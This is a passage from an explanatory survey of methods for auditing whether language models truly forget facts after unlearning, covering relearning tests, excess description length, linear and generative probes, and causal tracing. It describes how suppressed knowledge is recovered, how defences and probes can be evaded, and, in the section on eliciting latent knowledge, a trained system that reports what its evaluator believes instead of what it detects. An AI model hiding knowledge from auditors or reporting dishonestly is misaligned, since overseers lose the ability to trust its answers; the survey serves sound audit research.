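A failure to recover the birthdays could also mean that the test can't find hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, which pushed the model to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%, so the test can find birthdays hidden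 in this way.

Retraining a model on the facts in T and testing it on those in V might still miss facts that the model hides separately, each in a different part of the network, because undoing the hiding for T would then do nothing for V. A high score on V after retraining is good evidence that the facts were in the weights, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they were absent.

The test is also sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an early version of *Random Birthdays*, a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining with that version did recover the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on false facts.

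### Giving a reference model the same training

Many audits concern material that doesn't split into independent facts, such as a novel or the ability to write code. In these cases, an auditor who has a reference model can give it the same further training as the audited model and see how much it learns.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did this with TOFU's invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model has to see before it can complete the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Each model then trained for one pass through the retain set, the forget set or both. The results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, averaged over forget sets of three sizes, were:

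| Model | Before | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Training on both sets raised the RMU model's score by 0.70 and the reference model's by 0.02. Because the training text contained the answers, the RMU model's gain alone could not show whether it had recovered the knowledge or learned it from the text. But the reference model gained almost nothing from one pass through the same text, so nearly all of the RMU model's gain must have been recovery. Before the training, the RMU model had scored slightly below the reference model, so an auditor who tested it only then would have passed it.

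An auditor who trained the RMU model on only the forget set would have seen a score of 0.14, and one who used only the retain set would have seen 0.12, compared with 0.76 after training on both. The amount of training can't fully explain this difference. A pass through the forget set takes only about 50 steps, but the retain set is much larger and restored even less on its own.

### Comparing models that forgot equally

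Researchers often summarise a relearning test by the gap between a model's scores before and after further training. A small gap, which is supposed to indicate robust forgetting, can also occur when the model has forgotten little. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58% to 56%. Further training then produced no gain, because the model had almost nothing to regain.

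The gap can also mislead when both models have forgotten something. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the held-out-facts test on Llama-3.1-8B with newer unlearning methods. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), is an addition to existing ones. On cybersecurity questions that the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy, they report:

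| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| Strongest earlier combination | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| The same combination with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

MCU is a real improvement over the earlier combination, but only about half as large as the gaps suggest. The two models were less than 6 points apart after retraining, while MCU's gap was about 11 points smaller. The earlier combination's gap was inflated because it started at 20.2%, below chance, and would have gained about 5 points just by going back to ordinary guessing.

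Correcting for chance matters here as well. After retraining, the MCU model had regained only 20% of the original model's above-chance score, while the RMU model had regained 91%. Without the correction, the MCU model's score was 55% of the original's, which would make MCU look like a failure. The MCU model also kept its general knowledge, scoring 64.7% on MMLU against 65.1% for the original.

Whether MCU removes facts or only makes them slower to return is harder to say. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along a few directions in which they already vary a lot, and that further training quickly reverses those changes. MCU moves the unlearning into directions with less variation. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that training reverses along direction *k* after *t* steps is roughly

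1 − exp(−c · σ(k)² · t)

where σ(k)² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. If 10 steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse about 2% of it along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, where reaching 90% would take 1,000 steps. A short relearning test could therefore miss something that a long one would find. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training on related text couldn't restore the details specific to each fact, but the argument depends on the same simplifications.

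### Checking for collapse

A model can also resist relearning because the unlearning has badly damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave a fixed amount of further training to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each made with a different unlearning method for WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Six versions regained almost nothing. Three of those, including the gradient ascent and gradient difference versions, had collapsed. The other three had barely changed during the unlearning, so they had little to regain.

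The evaluation method TRIAGE separates these cases by comparing the square of each weight's gradient before and after unlearning. The gradient is the rate at which the model's loss changes as that weight changes. TRIAGE computes this measure for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. RMU changed the measure by 7% on the forget set and 0.2% on the general text. Gradient ascent changed it by 4% on the forget set and 15% on the general text, so it affected unrelated text more than its target.

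Checking perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, would have caught the same three collapsed models with much less work, so an auditor has little reason to skip it. Perplexity on the Wikipedia passages rose at least a hundredfold for all three and stayed the same for RMU.

An auditor can check the measures in a similar way. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 measures of forgetting on models that handle both images and text, controlling each model's exposure to the target knowledge. A statistical test like TOFU's was best at identifying which models had the knowledge, but rounding the weights or training the models further made it less reliable.

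### Learning rates and optimizers

The result of a relearning test also depends on how the auditor trains the model. A very low learning rate (the size of each training step) hardly changes the model, and a very high one damages it. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, made six passes through the data with each, and reported the best score.

They tested RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, with a longer list of learning rates and training lengths than in their other tests. Fine-tuning the defended model reached about the same accuracy as fine-tuning the undefended one. An auditor who tried only one or two settings might have concluded that the defence worked.

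But keeping the best of many scores also favours scores that are high by chance, which is probably part of why the model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% rather than 25%. A reference model therefore needs the same search as the model under audit, as well as the same amount of training.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, could matter just as much. Deeb and Roger used one called Lion, which takes only the direction from the gradients and moves every weight by the same amount at each step. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Lion would move two weights with gradients of 0.5 and 0.00001 by 0.000001 each. Gradient descent would move the first half as far and the second a hundred-thousandth as far. If unlearning has left very small gradients on the weights that a fact depends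 on, a test with plain gradient descent could miss a fact that Lion would recover. The main tests used only Lion, so they can't show how often this happens.

### How much the training had to supply

Splitting the material into T and V doesn't work for skills. Someone who practises half of a set of multiplication problems gets better at the other half, so a higher score on V could come from teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information the training had to supply. If a few bits are enough to bring out a skill, the model presumably had most of it already.

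They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that an answer with probability *p* costs −log₂ p bits. An answer the model considers 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one it considers 93% likely costs about 0.1. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages is

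MDL = the sum over *i* of ℓ(θ(i−1); x(i), y(i))

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the answer y(i) to question x(i), and θ(i−1) is the model just before it trains on that answer. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of this cost has nothing to do with learning, because even the final model finds the answers partly unpredictable. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part to get the excess description length:

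EDL = MDL − n · L

where *n* is the number of answers and L is the final model's average cost per answer on *new* questions.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no answers, and the cost falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1. In one model it falls after three answers, and in another it falls evenly throughout:

| | Falls after three answers | Falls evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's messages | 3 × 1 + 97 × 0.1 = 12.7 bits | 100 × 0.55 = 55 bits |
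| Cost with the final model | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits |
| EDL | 2.7 bits | 45 bits |

Both models start and finish training with the same scores, so we can't tell them apart by comparing those scores. But one needed about 3 bits of information from the answers, and the other needed 45. Three bits seem too few to teach a skill, though they could easily be enough to show a model which of its skills to use.

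If Alice's answers are coin tosses, her messages take 100 bits, and the final model still needs 100 bits for the next 100 tosses. The EDL is zero even if the model has memorised all of the first 100, because EDL counts only learning that carries over to new questions. For the same reason, EDL would be a poor measure of whether an auditor had retaught a set of birthdays. Birthdays are random answers to a model that hasn't learned them, and learning 628 of them doesn't help with the rest. The held-out-facts test works well in this situation, so the two methods are complementary.

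A single answer can sometimes supply many bits. If a model is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them gives "yes" for the next question, a "yes" provides 10 bits and identifies the rule, but such an answer is rare. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that a yes-or-no answer can carry this much information on average, when the average can't exceed 1 bit. Their broader point stands, because a model that already has a skill may only need to learn what kind of answer is expected. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which is expected.

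EDL also depends on the training procedure, so a single EDL figure is not a property of the model alone. If a lower learning rate made the first model need 30 answers instead of three, its EDL would be 30 + 7 − 10 = 27 bits, even though its weights held the same knowledge at the start.

Donoway and colleagues therefore put more weight on how EDL changes with the amount of data. When training elicits a skill, the EDL per example falls steadily as the data grows. When training teaches a skill, it may rise at first, because a model needs examples of several parts of the skill before it can use any of them well. (If a skill had 100 equally common parts, a model would need about 520 random examples to cover them all.) Learning an answer format can produce misleading, easy gains early on, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.

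### Experiments with a few bits and a few weights

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments in which models with 1 to 14 billion weights learned arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and the two patterns appeared as predicted. In the most convincing of these, the experimenters first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and then trained it on the target task. The information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. The experimenters knew that the skill was in the weights because they had put it there, much as Deeb and Roger had done with the hidden birthdays. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions, and reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance.

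The number of weights that have to change gives similar evidence. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only a small random selection of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took between a few thousand and tens of thousands of weights.

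At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as two or three lines of plain text. Half of a difficult skill could not plausibly fit in that space, so most of the skill must have been in the weights that didn't change. However, "up to half" is the best case, and part of the gap may have come from failing to answer in the expected format.

### A matter of degree

Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation and teaching as qualitatively different, and the opposite trends in EDL per example support this view. The mutual-information definition also distinguishes sharply between zero and positive mutual information, but a positive value can be large or small. Suppose there are eight equally likely founding years, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits. An unlearned model that can still narrow them down to two has kept 2 of those bits. If further training supplies the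 third, the restored answer is partly recovery and partly reteaching, and no test could assign it wholly to either.

Skills are even more likely to be mixed, with some parts already in the model and others missing. EDL per example rises at first when a model lacks many parts of a skill. If it lacks only a few, the rise should be smaller or too small to measure. The experiments that taught a related skill beforehand are consistent with this, since a model with more of the groundwork needed less information. The published results may separate recovery from reteaching so cleanly partly because the experiments used clear cases.

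For a skill, then, it is more useful to ask how much of the necessary information the model already had. An auditor with a reference model could measure the EDL of both models under the same training and take the difference. If the reference model needed 45 bits and the unlearned model needed 2.7, the unlearned model already had about 94% of the information the reference model had to get from training. If the unlearned model needed 20 bits, it already had a little over half. A defence like RepNoise, or a general collapse of the model, could raise the unlearned model's EDL to 45 bits without removing any information, so the auditor would still have to vary the training settings and check the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

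## What hidden states show, and what they miss

Further training changes a model's weights, so an auditor who uses it has to work out what the training added. A probe reads the model's activations without changing its weights, but the probe is also trained, so some of its output may come from its own training.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The auditor runs labelled statements through the model, records the hidden state *h* at one layer and one token, and fits a linear probe:

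p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and σ turns the result into a probability, *p*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for true statements and low for false ones. The auditor then tests the probe on new statements.

Researchers keep probes simple to limit what the probe itself can learn. But a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with fewer training examples than that, even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Its accuracy on its training examples therefore means very little.

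*Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows how much controls matter when testing whether activations reveal that a model has memorised a text, such as a standard software licence. A probe that had to separate one memorised text from one paraphrase succeeded in every model, but it could do this just by recognising the words. The experimenters therefore trained probes on several memorised texts and their paraphrases, and tested them on a text they had left out. They also had control probes separate two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. In the middle layers, the control probes were correct about 70% of the time for GPT-2 Medium and 80% for Mistral-7B, so comparing the main result with 50% would have wrongly counted this above-chance accuracy as memorisation. After subtracting the control result, the main probes had an average advantage of 19 to 35 percentage points in three models.

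A stricter control is a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. It still gave an average advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model, so more than half of the trained model's advantage may be unrelated to memorisation. But the random network's advantage peaked in the first layer and was gone by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 64 points after the fourth layer. The evidence of memorisation is therefore strongest in the middle layers.

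### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that somebody can decode the information. It doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore what the probe reads. One way to find out is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. When the experimenters did this after the fourth layer, the probe's advantage there fell from 64 points to 16, but the model went on reciting the memorised texts. Their tokens became at most about 11% less likely on average.

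So the model can recite without that direction. It may still use the information, since activations can carry the same information along several directions, and the later layers partly rebuilt the signal after the deletion. Showing that the information is decodable may be enough for an auditor worried about extraction, but an auditor who wants to predict what the model will write needs evidence that the model uses it.

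### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models hold more facts than their outputs reveal. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question they take right answers, plausible wrong answers and a method S that scores every answer using information from the model. Then

K = the share of right–wrong pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)

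An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external one, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They scored answers externally in three ways: by the probability that the model writes the answer, by the same probability adjusted for length, and by the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state after it had processed the question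 and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
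| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above the other four, but gives each less than a 50% chance of being right. A 50% cutoff would therefore reject all six answers. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

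The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (If the best external score put 60% of pairs in the right order, a 14% gap would mean about 68% for the probe.)

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Luck could account for some of this. The model got all 1,000 samples wrong on 56% of the questions, and the probe ranked the right answer first on about one in six of those. A random ranking would do as well if each question had only five distinct wrong answers. It would almost never do so with hundreds of wrong answers, as one might expect for the name of somebody's spouse, so the result is much stronger for questions with many candidates.

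Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the experimenters added the right answer wherever the samples lacked it, which they could do only because they already had it. The probe shows that the model's activations can be used to recognise a right answer, which is a weaker ability than producing one.

Two features of the design limit the conclusion. The definition of K averages over all wordings of a question, but the study used one wording for each because the experiments were expensive. A model that never produces "Volvo Buses" in response to one wording might do so in response to another. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other two scores in every case, and largely explains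 why Llama's gap was so small. It is unknown how much a better prompt would narrow the gap for Gemma.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what looks hidden is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems that each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid and half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

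A linear probe on its activations did far better. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and the experimenters trained the probe on 29 and tested it on the one they had left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe scored 0.96 on a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. (K is much the same idea applied within a single question.)

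Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the model's logit for NO from its logit for YES. This margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and it distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89 without any probe. But the margin was above zero for every problem, so a program that picks the likelier of the two answers would always pick YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations too high.

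Moving the threshold should then recover most of the lost accuracy. The experimenters fitted a single threshold on 29 structures, counted any margin above it as YES, and tested on the remaining structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82% and moved the average margin almost exactly to zero. The AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89, so the examples mostly corrected the threshold and taught the model little about logic.

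When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the probe with the margin gives three possible diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, according to the study |

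Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.08, and only that difference required activations to detect. The difference fell to about 0.01 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

"Absent" is too strong a name for the last diagnosis. A linear probe at one token can show only that the probe found nothing at that token, and letting a model reason first may produce an answer that wasn't yet in its activations. In the logic task, reasoning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 90%, well above its accuracy with the new threshold.

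The controls are more thorough than in most work of this kind. A probe might recognise an invalid conclusion because it sounds odd, without using the premises. When the experimenters removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, so much of the 0.96 came from the conclusions themselves. When they made conclusions invalid only by swapping two roles, which kept the words the same, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. They also tested a task about an ant walking on a grid, in which the candidate positions alone gave no clue to the answer. On short walks the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, but on long walks both were close to chance (0.58 and 0.54), so the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere.

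### What a threshold cannot explain

A wrong threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. If a model's bias toward replying "True" adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a question, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does K. For the same reason, worked examples might not help much if they mainly move the threshold, as they did in the logic task.

A bias that differs from one answer to the next can change K, though. A long or unusual name has a low probability of being written even when the model would accept it as correct, which is one reason to prefer the score based on "True". But that score can produce ties, which count as failures. In the Volvo example, it gave 0.980 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The difference between the logits for "True" and "False" might have separated them. If such ties are common near the top of the scale, K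 understates what the outputs contain.

Villuri and colleagues raise another objection, based on an experiment in which models had to write out their conclusions. A baseline using only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the 4-billion-weight model, the baseline's AUC was 0.95 under strict marking, compared with 0.82 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, so their mistakes were easy to see. The same shortcut should be weaker in Gekhman and colleagues' data, because a wrong company name looks much like a right one. It may still help somewhat, because some of the right answers came from a database and all of the wrong ones came from the model. Testing a probe on the answers without the questions would measure how much it helps.

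The threshold critique is a stronger objection to studies that compare a probe's choice with a model's choice. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 20 points more accurate than the model on TruthfulQA and 29 points more accurate on a test of age bias. On tests of science, medicine and social science, the difference was between −0.6 and 0.2 points. So the probe had almost no advantage on most of the tests that resemble an ordinary audit of knowledge.

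About half of the bias questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, and Llama chose it far too rarely. A probe trained on such questions can learn that "undetermined" is often right, which is a fact about the test. Park and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to give definite answers overrides what it has encoded. A simpler possibility is that the model has a fixed bias against "undetermined", which adjusting a few thresholds could correct.

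### Hidden states after unlearning

For a model that has gone through unlearning, the question is whether the hidden states still carry what the outputs no longer show. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a theorem. Let S be the sensitive information, R the last hidden state, C the text so far and Z the next token. The model computes its logits as WR + b. Now suppose that moving R in some direction changes every logit by the same amount, give or take ε. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the output probabilities barely change, whatever R contains in that direction. The theorem states that

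I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var

Var is the variance, along this direction, of the part of the hidden state that depends on S. N is a related measure of that part's spread and equals Var for a normal distribution. τ² is the variance of the noise. When N and Var are 15, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 2 bits about S, and the next token carries at most about 0.002 bits.

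The theorem proves only that this can happen, not that any unlearning method produces such a direction or puts a fact there. It also assumes that the hidden state contains random noise independent of the text so far. In an ordinary language model, that text determines the hidden state, so the theorem describes an idealised network. The basic point holds without the assumption, because if the output layer ignores a direction, information along it can't affect the output, but a probe can still read it.

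The experiments are better evidence about real models. Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a copy of the model's output layer to the hidden states of one layer at a time. They trained each copy to write the answers to 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. They did this for several unlearning methods on TOFU, the MUSE news articles and WMDP's biology questions. On all three, the generative probes usually recovered more from intermediate layers than the models gave in their answers. On the news articles, several models had almost stopped continuing passages word for word, but the probes still produced much of the text. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe on its 28th layer gave the right year, 2005.

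However, the output layer of the model used for TOFU has roughly 260 million weights, so a generative probe can learn a great deal itself. TOFU has 20 questions about each author. Unless the split between training and test questions kept each author's questions together, the probe trained on most of them and could have inferred some of the remaining answers. The held-out-facts test avoids this by using unrelated facts. For TOFU, the natural control would be to attach the same probes to a reference model. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead compare each probe with the original model and with the unlearned model's own answers, and neither comparison measures how much the probe learned.

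They also trained models to resist the probes, with mixed results. After brief further training on the news articles, the resulting model scored 26.8 on word-for-word continuation, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to withstand such training. That is 35% lower, although the paper's text gives 61%. On TOFU, the new method did no better than plain NPO after further training, so making a fact harder for a probe to read doesn't necessarily make it harder to recover.

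### How much information remains

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to measure the residue in bits. Let B and U be the hidden states of the original and unlearned models for the same text, and let Y be whether that text belongs to the forget set. They divide the original model's information about Y into two parts:

I(Y; B) = the part only B carries + the part B and U share

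They call these unlearned knowledge and residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they train one linear probe on each model, with a penalty when the two disagree. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, they report:

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
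| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Reference model, retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 |

The reference model is a useful control, and its score is close to zero, as it should be. But the figures can't be very accurate. The two parts should add up to the same total in every row, because the original model is the same, but they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The audit also measures whether a text was in the forget set, not what the text said. A model could recognize a name without being able to give any facts about the person.

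Goel and colleagues point out that their method gives a lower bound on the shared information, so a high residue is a clear warning. But a lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of information above it, so a residue near zero does not certify unlearning, although they suggest it could.

### When a probe finds nothing

The results for RMU show that a low reading can't prove knowledge was removed. RMU had the lowest residue of any unlearning method in Goel and colleagues' audit. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, it also did well in the original WMDP experiments, where linear probes found little at any layer. But in the relearning tests, further training restored most of what RMU models had seemed to forget. The generative probes also extracted more from RMU models than from NPO models on the WMDP questions, although RMU models scored lower on the multiple-choice version.

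The way RMU works suggests an explanation. It pushes activations at one layer towards a single random vector, so questions about two different viruses may produce nearly the same activations from that layer on. A linear probe would then have little to distinguish them by. The later layers may still store the facts in their weights but no longer receive the input needed to retrieve them. If so, further training that repairs the damaged layer would restore many facts at once.

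Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, reproduced something similar in a network small enough to follow in detail. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they left the compressing part unchanged, restoring a single number in the output layer raised the AUC for that feature from about 0.50 to 0.82. When that part could also change, restoring the number had no effect, and a linear probe fell almost to chance, from 0.87 to 0.51. More flexible predictors could still detect the feature, so an auditor using only a linear probe would have wrongly reported it as gone.

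A probe can also seem to find nothing because its answers are reversed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained a model so that the direction the original probes used no longer separated memorised texts from paraphrases. New probes then classified every held-out text wrongly at the deepest layer. Flipping those answers gives 100% accuracy, so the 0% score does not show that the distinction was removed. The paper therefore recommends reporting the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy.

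This correction needs a new baseline because it makes unlucky results look like successes. In that experiment, the original model and three unlearned ones all had a corrected accuracy of 93% at the deepest layer. The experimenters present this as evidence that unlearning leaves the trace of memorisation in place. But there were only a few texts, and when they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, 5% of the runs also reached 93%. The original readings each came from a single layer, so they may be more meaningful than that comparison suggests, but they are weak evidence that any trace survived.

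### Activations and weights

Activations depend on the prompt, so a probe on the activations for "Name Harry Potter's owl" tests only the model's response to that sentence. The set of elicitation methods E must therefore include the input, even when nobody reads the model's answer.

Auditors also have to report which activations they read and what type of probe they used. The model in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* was first trained to resist probes only at the last token. Probes that averaged activations over all tokens still identified memorised texts 91–96% of the time in the middle layers. When the experimenters extended the training to these averages, a linear probe fell to 55% at one layer, but a non-linear classifier still reached 79% there. An auditor could have reported success or failure for the same model, depending on which tokens and type of probe they chose.

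Weights don't change with the prompt, but nobody can read a fact directly from them. The auditor has to intervene, for example by rounding the weights, altering some of them or training the model further, and then observe the output. Each of these is an elicitation method with its own budget, and the results depend on the size of the rounding step or the choice of training text, just as answers depend on wording. Causal tracing, which is used to find the layers that matter to a fact, also works one prompt at a time.

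Probing and further training therefore have different weaknesses. A probe leaves the audited weights unchanged, so if it passes its controls, a positive result applies to the model the auditor was given, though only for the inputs tested. Further training can recover facts that no current activation reveals, as with RMU, but it may also reteach them. An auditor who can use both methods should do so, and should treat a success with either as stronger evidence than a failure.

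When nobody can retrain a language model from scratch, auditors also lack a standard for what real forgetting looks like in its hidden states. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) were able to retrain ten image classifiers without the forgotten class and measure how much their activations varied. They treat a model outside that range as showing signs of incomplete forgetting, but say explicitly that being inside it doesn't certify that a model has forgotten.

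### Training a model to report what it knows

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that a model will report what it knows when asked, although training it to do so would be simpler than reading its hidden states. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable.

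Suppose a system is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. The engineer is right about every training example but would miss subtle faults in some other code. One system could learn to report its own best judgement, and another could learn to report what the engineer would conclude. Both would give the same answers on the training examples and receive the same reward, so a training method that selects systems only by their performance on those examples has no basis for favouring the honest one. Their answers can differ on code with subtle faults, because the second system will call the code correct even if it has detected the fault.

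The proof shows that such training *may* produce the dishonest system, but not how likely that is. It also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, and it does not rule out methods that use a model's internals. A probe can still face the same problem, because an auditor can label only the examples that somebody is able to check, and a probe trained on them might also learn to track what people believe.

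The problem hardly arises for a fact like the name of Harry Potter's owl, because the auditor already knows the answer and can check against it. It becomes serious when a model may know something its evaluators don't, such as whether an untested step in a laboratory procedure would work.

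## Where a fact is stored, and what editing it shows

Probes read activations, but anyone who wants to change or delete a fact has to change weights and needs some idea of which ones matter. Researchers have looked for these weights by disturbing a model's computation and seeing what restores the right answer, then tested their conclusions by editing the weights they found.

### Tracing the Space Needle

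Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They run the model on it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
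3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a hidden state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding, and MLPs contributed much more to it than attention did.

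A restored state might only identify the building in the prompt, with later layers retrieving the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. So the effect of the low-layer states seems to depend on the MLPs in between. The researchers proposed that these MLPs take in a subject and output its properties, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

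### Writing a new association

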